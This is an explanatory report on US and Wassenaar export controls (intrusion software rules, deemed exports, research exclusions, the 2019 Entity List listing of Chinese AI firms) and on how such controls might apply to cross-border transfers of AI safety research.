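# Surveillance Technology Export Controls as a Precedent for Restricting AI Safety Research Transfers

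## What export controls restrict and how AI safety research crosses borders

Export controls are laws that restrict what people and companies may send abroad. Governments first wrote them for weapons and later extended them to dual-use items, meaning civilian goods, software and information that also have military, terrorist or police uses. Most controls are licence requirements rather than flat bans. The exporter must ask a government office for permission, which the office can grant, grant with conditions or refuse. Cremean (2025) writes in *AI Export Controls* that the American system serves national security and regional stability, and is meant to stop the spread of weapons used in war, terrorism and human rights abuse.

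Since 2013, several governments have applied such controls to surveillance technology, partly to protect human rights. A state may use imported spyware or face-recognition systems against dissidents or minorities, and the exporting country can block the sale. In 2019, for example, the United States restricted exports to a group of Chinese AI companies over repression in the Xinjiang region.

AI safety research raises a related problem. Researchers develop methods for making an AI model behave as intended and for testing whether it does. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or disallowed under a written policy. Both methods work regardless of what the policy forbids. A developer can use the same procedure to train a model to refuse requests for nerve agent instructions or questions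 about a banned political party. Human-rights-based export controls exist for technology that serves repression. Whether governments could or should extend them to safety methods depends largely on what the law counts as an export, and much of what safety researchers send abroad does not qualify.

### Three designs

American law divides most export control work among three departments. The State Department licenses arms exports, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department oversees dual-use exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

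A list-based control applies to products or technologies described on a list. BIS gives each entry on its Commerce Control List a code. Certain advanced computing chips, for instance, fall under 3A090, and a US company needs a licence to ship them to China whether the buyer is a bank or an army laboratory.

In January 2025 BIS added an entry to its control list, 4E091, covering the weights of certain advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numerical parameters that encode what a model has learned. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS was treating weights as a kind of know-how and not as software, which carries the letter D. BIS never enforced the control and announced its rescission in May 2025, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule that formally rescinded it. The entry came off the list on 19 November 2026, as Morrison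 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

An end-user control applies to a named recipient, regardless of what is being exported. The main American example is the Entity List. BIS uses it for parties that it reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. These parties can be companies, research institutions, government bodies or individuals. Some entries cover only certain listed items. BIS notes that others cover everything subject to the EAR, including the large group of unlisted items that the regulations call EAR99. For example, a desk chair is EAR99, so an American supplier can sell one to most Chinese universities without a licence, but needs a licence if the university's entry covers everything subject to the EAR.

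A catch-all control restricts exports based on how the buyer intends to use an item, even if the item is not on a control list. It applies when the exporter knows of the intended use or the government has told the exporter about it. BIS's *Part 744* prohibits unlicensed exports of any item subject to the EAR for use in defined nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities. If a firm takes an order for ordinary, unlisted steel valves and then learns that the customer will install them in a plant that makes nerve agents, it needs a licence to export them.

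American lawyers often use "catch-all" more broadly. Cremean, for example, includes the Entity List. The narrower sense is more useful here because an exporter can check a name against a list in minutes but has to investigate how a product will be used. Regulators also combine lists with use-based controls. The November 2026 rule covers listed chips, but one of its new licence requirements applies only when the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

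Under each design the sender normally applies for the licence. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the regulations, defines the applicant as the person who applies and has the authority to determine and control the export. A Chinese customer therefore relies on its American supplier to apply. US-origin items stay under the EAR wherever they go, so a foreign company that sends one to a third country may need its own licence for the "reexport". In the European Union, exporters apply to the authorities of a member state. American exporters must work out for themselves how the rules classify an item and whether its recipient or use means they need a licence, although they can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion. Mistakes can bring civil or criminal penalties.

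### Software, know-how and deemed exports

The EAR cover software and "technology" as well as machines, because a buyer who cannot import a machine could otherwise import the blueprints. Export law defines technology narrowly, as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including drawings, formulae, manuals and conversation. Information that does not meet the definition is generally outside the EAR.

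BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, defines a "release" of technology or source code. A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. An engineer who describes a proprietary process on a video call to Shanghai has therefore exported it, just as if they had emailed the manual.

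Under US law, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get at sensitive technical information, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*. If someone at a California chip laboratory shows a controlled design to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a student visa, the laboratory needs the same licence as it would to send the design to China. It would not need a licence if that person held a green card, because the rule exempts permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses, such as refugees. The rule covers only technology and human-readable source code, so it does not apply to object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

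### Published information and fundamental research

Applied without limits, these rules would require licences for a large part of ordinary science. Two exclusions prevent that.

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published information, meaning unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Material counts as published if it is available on an open website, in a public library, through a subscription open to anyone or at a conference that the interested public can attend. The exclusion also covers unpublished manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that authors send to foreign co-authors (in Beijing, for example), journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the authors intend the material to become public if a journal or conference accepts it.

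BIS has made exceptions to the exclusion for published material. Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR even after publication, as do certain files, posted online, that a machine can use directly to make a gun frame or receiver. BIS also states that Part 734 describes how far it has exercised its legal authority, not how far that authority extends, so the exclusion is partly a policy choice.

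Section 734.8 excludes what fundamental research produces from the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion covers companies as well as universities, because the test is freedom to publish. It still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. But once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, that result becomes subject to the EAR until the restriction ends.

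The section exempts research findings from export controls, but not every input to the research. If a company lends a university controlled source code for a project, the code remains controlled even though the findings are not.

Exemptions are worded differently outside the United States. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states agree common lists of arms and dual-use items, exempts technology "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", and the EU's control list uses the same terms. The public-domain test closely resembles the American one, since both depend on whether the material is available without restrictions on passing it further. The exemption for "basic scientific research" is less similar, although the American glossary includes the phrase and defines it as work undertaken principally to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable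 facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

The American exclusion depends on whether researchers intend to publish, while the Wassenaar exclusion depends on the purpose of the work. Much AI safety research has a practical purpose. A European team that attacks a chatbot to repair its weaknesses would struggle to call the project basic research, because it has a specific aim. The team would have to rely on the public-domain exemption once the results were published. An American team that planned to publish would be protected from the start. For listed technology, that difference could determine whether two laboratories may exchange drafts.

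### The forms a transfer takes

AI safety work crosses borders in at least seven forms. The table applies the wording of the two American exclusions to each.

| Form of transfer | Normal position | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Outside the EAR | A special exception, like the one for encryption software |
| Open model weights | Outside, if anyone may download them and pass them on | Access for approved users only, or terms that forbid sharing |
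| Code | Outside once it is in a public repository | A decision to keep it in-house |
| Unpublished test set | Outside if the authors intend to release it | A decision to keep it secret |
| Evaluation results | Outside if published or on their way to publication | A confidentiality agreement with the model's developer |
| Hands-on advice | Outside if it conveys only public knowledge | Passing on unpublished methods, in speech or writing |
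| Visiting researcher | Outside if the visitor sees only published work or fundamental research | Access to proprietary methods or source code |

Openness has long been the norm in AI. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that general-purpose algorithms had been published as fundamental research, some of them decades earlier, and that companies gave away their main software libraries for commercial reasons. Even the short-lived control on model weights did not cover open models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

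Safety researchers have reasons for secrecy that other AI researchers lack. A collection of prompts that reliably break a model's safeguards would help attackers if it became public. A test of dangerous knowledge loses its value once developers can train on the questions. But withholding such material removes the exclusions' protection, so the more dangerous a piece of safety work would be in public, the less likely the exclusions are to cover it. Flynn recalls the outcry in 2019 when the non-profit laboratory OpenAI held back a trained language model for fear of misuse while releasing the software and much of the dataset. As the rules are worded, the EAR covered the withheld model but not the released software.

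Evaluation results are harder to classify, because some may not be "technology". A score alone, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused, is hardly necessary for developing or using anything. A confidential report that traces each failure to its cause and proposes a change in training comes much closer to meeting the definition.

Advice can also fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly govern items. A consultant who explains published methods to a foreign laboratory releases nothing the EAR control. The EAR directly restrict some support by US persons, chiefly support related to weapons of mass destruction, missiles or military intelligence. Treasury sanctions go further by barring Americans from providing almost any service, including advice drawn from a textbook, to a laboratory on the Treasury's list of blocked persons (the SDN list).

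A separate exclusion in the EAR could matter for official cooperation on AI safety. It lets participants in standards work share unlisted technology and software, and some listed kinds, if they intend to publish the resulting standard. American and Chinese engineers drafting a public standard for testing chatbots could therefore exchange unpublished, unlisted methods for that purpose without a licence.

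Material that falls outside every exclusion is subject to the EAR but may not need a licence. BIS warns against confusing the two, because a licence requirement has to come from some other part of the regulations. For example, a secret set of test prompts that matches no entry on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99. An American laboratory could ordinarily send it to an unlisted Chinese university without a licence, unless the laboratory knew of a prohibited use. It would need a licence if the university had an Entity List entry covering all items subject to the EAR. If the laboratory had already posted the prompts on a public website for anyone to copy, they would not be subject to the EAR, so the Entity List would not restrict them.

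## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, revealed that repressive governments had spied on dissidents with software from Western companies. Hinck (2018) describes the response in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to the Libyan government, which activists said had enabled torture. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, and other organisations pressed the British government to restrict sales of software that could intercept email, instant messages and webcam images.

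In 2013 the British and French governments raised surveillance exports at the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that December its members added two kinds of surveillance technology to their common list of dual-use items. One addition dealt with "intrusion software", roughly code that breaks into a phone or computer, and the other with systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, that the drafters wanted to curb exports of products like FinFisher, spyware that its makers marketed to secret police agencies.

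Wassenaar was an unusual place for a human rights measure. *The export control regimes* (Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues) lists its aims as promoting transparency and responsibility in the arms and dual-use trade and preventing "destabilising accumulations" of such goods. Its members decide by consensus, and their commitments are politically but not legally binding. No member can review or veto another's exports (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*). The members added the two entries because of human rights concerns but did not write a human rights test into them, so a government could license a sale of spyware to a secret police force without breaking its Wassenaar commitments.

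### What the intrusion software entries covered

The drafters had to define spyware by what its code does, since a control list cannot refer to a buyer's motives. Under their definition, the software must be specially designed or modified "to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools', or to defeat 'protective countermeasures'" on a computer or network-capable device. It must also either extract or modify data, or change "the standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs "externally provided instructions".

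The second part describes how most break-ins work. A program normally carries out its instructions in the order its author intended. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in the program to make it run instructions supplied by the attacker instead.

BIS later copied the definition and its explanatory notes into a proposed American rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), published in the Federal Register. Under the notes, monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls. Protective countermeasures include sandboxing, which keeps a program from affecting the rest of the machine, and randomizing the layout of memory so that an attacker cannot predict it. The notes exclude debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices from the definition.

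Wassenaar's members did not control intrusion software itself. They controlled three things connected with it:

- systems, equipment and programs whose makers specially designed them to create, run, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- the software and technology for making those systems
- the technology for developing intrusion software

For a product like FinFisher, the first of these entries covers the operator's system, which creates the spyware, installs it on a target's phone and sends it commands, but not the copy running on the phone.

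Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* gives the drafters' reason for this indirect approach, based on discussions with officials and technical experts who had worked on the text. A control on malware would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples of it. The drafters also told the group that they had never meant to catch legitimate research tools. Privacy International found this plausible, partly because the British government was investing £860 million over five years in promoting its cyber security industry and had little reason to burden it. The group concluded that the controls would not cover vulnerability reports or zero-day exploits, which attack flaws still unknown to the software's maker. It remained worried about commercial penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their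 own networks by attacking them.

The 2013 Wassenaar text did not control exploits themselves, but its control on technology for developing intrusion software covered the unpublished knowledge needed to write them. This weakened the protection the drafters had intended. Privacy International relied on the drafters' intent when it gave assurance that vulnerability reports were not controlled, because nothing in the text exempted such reports.

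Suppose an American researcher tests a smart meter for a Japanese manufacturer under a confidentiality agreement. The researcher finds a flaw and proves it with a short exploit that gets past the meter's memory protections and makes it run a harmless program. The exploit is intrusion software because it defeats a protective countermeasure and diverts the meter's standard execution path, but the researcher can email it to Tokyo without a licence. The accompanying report explains how to make the attack work reliably despite the protections, so it is technology for developing intrusion software. The exemption for published material does not apply, because the confidentiality agreement keeps the report out of the public domain. Under the rule BIS proposed in 2015, the researcher would have needed a licence to send the report to the manufacturer.

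The wording also covered some ordinary defensive tools. Antivirus firms study captured malware in a sandbox, a sealed environment that runs the malware and exchanges data with it. Bratus, a computer security researcher at Dartmouth College, pointed out in a comment to BIS that such a sandbox is software specially designed to communicate with intrusion software (Bratus 2015).

A year earlier, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) had used a less convincing example, Microsoft's Detours. This software library intercepts and changes a program's execution path, and engineers use it to patch, monitor and debug other software. Detours clearly meets the second part of the definition, but it probably doesn't meet the first, which requires that the software be designed to evade detection or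 defeat protections.

Bratus and colleagues wanted to replace the definition. Surveillance software must send data out of the device, so they proposed controlling "exfiltration software", meaning software designed to transmit data it did not itself create, without the informed permission of the data's creator or the device's user. Their definition was based on consent rather than technique. It would cover police spyware that secretly copies messages, but not an exploit that only opens a calculator program to prove that a flaw exists. Wassenaar's members kept the original definition.

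### The entry on network surveillance

The second addition of 2013, which appears in the American list as 5A001.j, covers "IP network communications surveillance" systems. IP is the Internet Protocol, the standard that carries internet traffic. The entry applies only to a system that performs three functions on a "carrier class" network, such as a national internet backbone:

- analysing traffic at the application layer, where the content of emails and web pages is visible
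- extracting selected content and metadata, such as messages, attachments or records of who contacted whom
- indexing what it extracts

The system must also be specially designed both to map the relationships of an individual or group and to search by "hard selectors", meaning data tied to a person, such as a name, email address or phone number. The entry excludes systems specially designed for marketing or for managing a network's quality of service.

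A product that lacks any one of the five functions falls outside the entry. Equipment that inspects a country's traffic and blocks forbidden websites, for instance, is not covered unless it can also search for named people and map their contacts. BIS noted that an exporter may not avoid the control by selling the parts separately while knowing that the buyer will combine them. Ruohonen and Kimppa judged the scope relatively narrow and aimed at mass surveillance. The entry caused much less trouble than the one on intrusion software, and BIS received far fewer comments about it in 2015. Security firms rarely need to map the social contacts of a whole population, so the control hardly affects their work.

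### The American proposal of 2015

The European Union adopted the new entries word for word, effective from the end of 2014, according to *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019). The United States does not adopt Wassenaar's changes automatically. BIS first drafts its own version and often asks industry for comments.

The proposal BIS published on 20 May 2015 would have required a licence to send any listed item to any country except Canada, and almost none of the usual exceptions would have applied. BIS said that the entries covered penetration-testing products, and that technology for developing intrusion software included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It promised to look favourably on applications to export to most American subsidiaries, to business partners in certain allied countries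 and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Officials would consider other applications case by case, taking account of human rights. They would presumptively refuse applications for items that had or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a machine.

The proposal therefore contained the human rights test that Wassenaar lacked. It was also broader in practice than Privacy International had expected from its talks with the drafters. BIS acknowledged it did not know what effect the rule would have and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

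The federal comment website shows 264 responses, and BIS later put the total at almost 300. BIS grouped the objections into three categories in its eventual Federal Register rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe what governments wanted to control. Many objected to the burden of licensing transactions that improve security, and many warned that the control on technology could cripple legitimate research.

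Companies such as Symantec, FireEye and Google opposed the proposal and had commercial reasons to do so. Human Rights Watch, the digital rights groups Access and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and others also objected, in joint comments that Lichtenbaum and colleagues cite. Human rights organisations had pushed for the 2013 controls, so their objections to the American version are harder to dismiss as self-interest.

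Bratus described how the rule would affect a university laboratory. Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals, so the deemed export rule would apply to conversations with them about unpublished attack methods. His group's work on electricity-grid devices depended on confidentiality agreements, because manufacturers would not otherwise provide the equipment. Security conferences earned much of their income from private training courses. Because the organisers did not publish the course materials, they would have had to screen students by nationality.

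BIS tried to calm these fears by publishing answers to 32 frequently asked questions. The agency explained that information about a vulnerability and its causes would remain uncontrolled, but that information needed to build an exploit that could "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures" would require a licence. Bratus replied that software makers valued this second kind of research most, because it identifies the flaws they urgently need to repair, whereas flaws that existing protections block are a low priority.

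BIS had stressed that researchers could still send each other exploits and malware samples. Bratus answered that a sample without an explanation forces the recipient to repeat the analysis. Defenders need to understand the mechanism behind an attack to block the whole class of similar attacks, and they increasingly rely on tools that find flaws by generating exploits automatically. The entries covered both the explanations and the tools.

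### Chilling effects

Most of the comments were predictions of harm, because the American rule never took effect in that form. The clearest documented case of actual harm came from Japan, which had already put the 2013 wording into its own law. It involved Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into phones, browsers and other products. Hewlett-Packard (HP) sponsored the contest through its Zero Day Initiative, which bought the exploits and gave the details to the products' makers so they could fix the flaws. The mobile edition was scheduled for a security conference in Tokyo in November 2015.

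HP withdrew its sponsorship of the hacking contest. In a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, the company blamed the complexity of obtaining "real-time import/export licenses". An HP spokeswoman told Threatpost, a security news site, that details had to pass from the researcher to HP and then to the manufacturer during the contest, and that HP saw no clear way to license those transfers quickly. HP had reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice, though she would not confirm the figure.

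In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, an announcement to a security mailing list, the organiser Ruiu (2015) called the contest the first "bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. The control had driven away the main sponsor, but Ruiu planned to hold the contest anyway and asked others to contribute prize money.

Some of the caution went further than the text required. Earlier in 2015, the Zero Day Initiative had emailed contestants to warn that "exploits are export controlled items" and advise them to consult lawyers, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. The drafters had deliberately left exploits uncontrolled. But contestants also had to explain how their exploits worked, and the control on technology could cover that explanation, so it was safer for a company's lawyers to treat both as controlled.

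Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who later advised the American negotiators, saw similar caution among individuals. She told CyberScoop, for *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*, that uncertainty had led to "self-censorship" even in the United States, where no rule was in force. She added that even a white paper describing an intrusion technique would have needed a licence. The public-domain exemption covers published papers, but her claim could be true of one that circulated privately. One sponsor's withdrawal and the testimony of people who opposed the controls show that the effects were real, but nobody appears to have measured how much research was lost.

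### Renegotiation and the 2017 exemptions

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal after comments on it and criticism from Congress. The department could have narrowed the American rule on its own, but many of the objections were to the Wassenaar wording. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry groups that the United States would not implement the 2013 intrusion software controls and would ask Wassenaar's members to delete them.

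At the December 2016 meeting, the Wassenaar members refused the American request and accepted only minor changes, although the American delegation had brought technical experts from the security industry. The delegation returned with a more modest request in 2017, and that December the members agreed to narrow the controls without removing them.

| Part of the control | 2013 wording | After December 2017 |
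|---|---|---|
| Definition of intrusion software | Two-part test of design and function | Unchanged |
| Listed systems and software | For "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software |
| Software updates | No specific exemption | Exempts software limited to basic updates that the system's owner or operator authorises |
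| Technology | Covers technology for developing intrusion software | Exempts technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response |

In the security industry, "command and control" means the channel through which an operator sends orders to malicious software. The phrase fits a spyware console better than it fits a malware sandbox, which communicates with malware to observe it.

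The members defined vulnerability disclosure as identifying or reporting a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. They defined cyber incident response as exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. The researcher who tested the smart meter could now send the full report to the manufacturer in Tokyo without a licence, because the manufacturer is responsible for the repair.

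Moussouris told CyberScoop that arms control officials call such exemptions "end-use decontrol" and dislike them because they think they are too easy to get around. The same technical explanation is exempt when a researcher sends it to a manufacturer for repair but controlled when a broker sends it to a spyware company, so an official who intercepts it cannot tell from the contents which rule applies. The members therefore added a note preserving each government's right to check exporters' compliance.

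The American negotiators overcame the reluctance with detailed examples. During a global attack such as the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, defenders in many countries share attack tools and analyses with one another. Moussouris argued that if each exchange needed a licence, the applications would overwhelm any licensing system.

### The American rule of 2021

BIS took almost four more years to adopt the intrusion software and network surveillance entries. In October 2018 it adopted only the rest of Wassenaar's 2017 list. It published a rule covering those entries on 21 October 2021, and the rule took effect on 7 March 2022.

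The American rule followed the 2017 wording and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send controlled items without applying for a licence if the transaction meets set conditions. ACE covers most destinations, so in practice exporters need a licence only for certain countries, recipients and uses.

ACE does not apply to countries on BIS's terrorism and embargo lists, or generally to governments in a larger group of countries that BIS considers a security or proliferation concern, including China and Russia. It also excludes private recipients in some of those countries, with exceptions for banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies, and for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Under ACE, an American firm could sell a listed intrusion tool to a German software company, or to a private hospital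 in China that wanted to test its own network, but it would need a licence to sell the same tool to a Chinese software company.

The exporter also loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with an information system without the owner's authorisation. This condition is close to the consent test that Bratus and colleagues proposed in 2014, although BIS applied it to the item's use, not its definition. When BIS revised the rule in 2022, it added the same condition to its separate exception for encryption products. Otherwise a spyware company could have added encryption to its product and exported it under that more generous exception.

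ACE also removed most of the licensing problem for foreign students. It covers deemed exports except those to nationals of embargoed or terrorism-listed countries and to people acting for restricted governments. A professor can therefore discuss unpublished attack methods with a Chinese doctoral student who is not acting for a restricted government.

BIS expected about 170 additional licence applications a year and put the total cost of the paperwork at $2,520. That figure assumes that each application takes about half an hour, and it leaves out the time lawyers spend deciding whether a company needs to apply, the expense HP reportedly faced in 2015. One commenter called the estimate far too low, but BIS noted in the final rule (Federal Register, 2022) that nobody had offered an alternative. BIS received only 12 comments this time, down from almost 300, which suggests that the exemptions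 and ACE had resolved most of the objections, though some critics may have lost interest after six years.

Human rights were again part of the motive for the rule but not a stated reason for control. The Commerce Department said the rule would help ensure that American companies were not "fueling authoritarian practices" (law firm Wiley, *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools*, 2021), but BIS listed national security and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control. In 2015, BIS had also proposed a regional stability control that included an explicit human rights review, but the 2021 rule left out that control.

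### Effects on spyware sales

There is little public evidence on whether the controls reduced spyware sales to repressive governments, and that evidence shows no sign of a large effect. Hinck wrote in January 2018 that European companies' sales of surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had continued to come to light, although the EU had applied the intrusion software controls since 2015. The EU responded by reforming its own law, which since 2021 has included a catch-all control on unlisted surveillance items.

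Continued sales do not prove that the controls had no effect. Some exporters may have lost licences or abandoned deals without this becoming public, and nobody knows how many sales would have taken place without the controls. Ruohonen and Kimppa described knowledge of the market for offensive security products as extremely limited. The design of the controls also gives reason to expect modest results. Wassenaar does not tell officials when to refuse a licence, so a government that wants to support its spyware industry can approve the exports.

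Some sellers also operate from countries outside the arrangement. Israel, which has a large spyware industry, is not a member but adopts Wassenaar's list through its own law. According to Hinck, Israel's government tried to define intrusion software more rigorously in early 2016, but a few months later it substantially reduced its licensing requirements.

### Exempting defensive purposes by name

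The 2017 changes left the 2013 definition of intrusion software in place. Bill Wright, Symantec's head of government affairs, welcomed the changes but told CyberScoop that the definition's "vast over-breadth" was still the basic problem. The negotiators had made the control tolerable by exempting know-how exchanged for two defensive purposes, vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The exemption applies regardless of who receives the information, so an American researcher can explain a flaw even to a Chinese ministry if the ministry is responsible for fixing it.

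The exemption covered only named purposes, and several commenters told BIS in 2021 that researchers often share attack methods without a particular fix in mind, for example to prevent future incidents. This practice is common wherever defenders study attacks, including in AI red-teaming. The commenters asked BIS to widen the definitions or to extend the fundamental research exclusion to exploits shared for research. BIS declined to change the rule, replying that much of the activity they described was already outside the control, and promised further guidance.

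Another company objected that it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before discussing vulnerabilities with them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this but kept the requirement, because a restricted government could otherwise obtain the tools through people acting on its behalf. A security team that reports a flaw to the manufacturer can rely on the exemption. But if it privately sends the same exploit method to an independent researcher in Shanghai to help develop a general defence, it has to find out who employs that researcher and may need a licence.

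## The 2019 US listing of Chinese AI firms over Xinjiang

The Wassenaar negotiators struggled to define spyware without also covering the tools used to defend against it. An end-user control avoids this problem because it applies to named buyers. In October 2019 BIS added 28 Chinese organisations, 20 police bodies and 8 technology companies, to the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in China's north-western Xinjiang region.

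Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* (2019) reported that more than 1.5 million people were believed to have been in Xinjiang's internment camps since April 2017. Beijing first denied that the camps existed and later called them boarding schools for vocational training. The broadcaster, funded by the US government, had also documented how the authorities used surveillance technology to compile a database on citizens and track their movements, hoping to predict crime and unrest.

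Of the eight companies, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu developed AI, especially face recognition. iFlytek made voice-recognition software, and Xiamen Meiya Pico specialised in forensic data analysis. Hikvision, with more than 34,000 employees, and Dahua, with more than 16,000, led the world in video surveillance. Radio Free Asia described the eighth, Yixin Science and Technology, as a nanotechnology firm.

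### Findings, committee and standard of proof

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its findings in a few sentences of *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). It found that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" those activities. It tied all 28 entities to human rights abuses in China's "campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance". The rule does not separately describe what each company had built or sold.

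The End-User Review Committee makes these decisions. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed.

The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation meets the list's test. A significant risk of future involvement is enough, so officials do not have to prove a past offence. They did not publish the facts behind the 2019 listings.

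BIS did not have to ask for public comments on the listings, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual consultation. The listings took effect on 9 October 2019, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. By comparison, the American version of the intrusion software controls took eight years and two rounds of public comment.

SenseTime said it was "deeply disappointed", according to WorldECR's *Chinese companies added to Entity List for Uighur abuse role* (2019). The company added that it obeyed the law wherever it operated and was developing a code of ethics for AI.

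Baker McKenzie (2019), an international law firm, noted that BIS had apparently never before used the list against companies accused of rights violations "not otherwise involving items subject to the EAR". BIS could list SenseTime for its part in the repression without having to show that the company had used American technology, and then cut it off from all kinds of American goods. By the same reasoning, BIS could list a company for using AI to censor, even if that company had developed all the software itself.

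### What a listing stops

All 28 entries are of the broadest kind, requiring a licence for everything subject to the EAR. The requirement applies whether the organisation is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the final user, and no licence exceptions are available. It also applies to sellers outside the United States, so a distributor in Singapore needs a BIS licence to send American-made processors from its warehouse to Hikvision.

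BIS reviews applications for most items under a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome. The rule lists a few exceptions that BIS considers case by case, mainly equipment for detecting explosives, chemical hazards or radiation, some of the related software and technology, and protective gear, including certain medical and consumer products. BIS would therefore weigh an application to sell an American bomb detector to the police in Kashgar, a city in western Xinjiang, on its merits, but would presume denial if the item were an office printer.

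The Entity List entries restricted new deliveries to the companies, but they kept the equipment they already owned and could go on selling surveillance systems to any police force. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross therefore overstated the effect when he said the action would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations".

Americans could also still buy from the listed companies. The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020) pointed out that they could legally invest in SenseTime and use its products, and that the company's backers included the investment firm Fidelity and the chipmaker Qualcomm. Other laws restricted some of this business. A 2018 statute had already barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua cameras. In December 2021 the Treasury prohibited Americans from buying SenseTime's publicly traded securities by placing the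 company on a separate list of firms connected with China's military-industrial complex.

The companies could also still use published research. A SenseTime engineer could download an American laboratory's face-recognition code from a public repository and build a product with it, although the laboratory would have needed a licence to email the company its proprietary code.

A listing also has limited reach because it normally covers only the organisation it names, not separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed parties, but suspended it less than two months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

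### MIT's ties with SenseTime and iFlytek

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had research ties to two of the eight companies. SenseTime co-founder Tang Xiao'ou helped announce a partnership with MIT in February 2018 as part of a university-wide AI initiative. Later that year, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory signed a five-year agreement with iFlytek. The agreement covered AI, language processing and human-computer interaction, according to MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*.

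Within days of the listing, MIT said it would review its relationships with all the listed organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company* (2019). It ended its collaboration with iFlytek in February 2020, after examining a planned project under new, stricter guidelines on funding from China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. MIT did not give its reasons or describe the project. Its vice president for research, Maria Zuber, said only that the university took concerns about national security, economic security and human rights seriously. The outcome of the SenseTime review is unclear.

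The listing alone did not require MIT to end either relationship. Accepting research money from a company is not an export, and the fundamental research exclusion covered results that MIT meant to publish. The university would therefore have needed a licence only to share restricted results or proprietary software.

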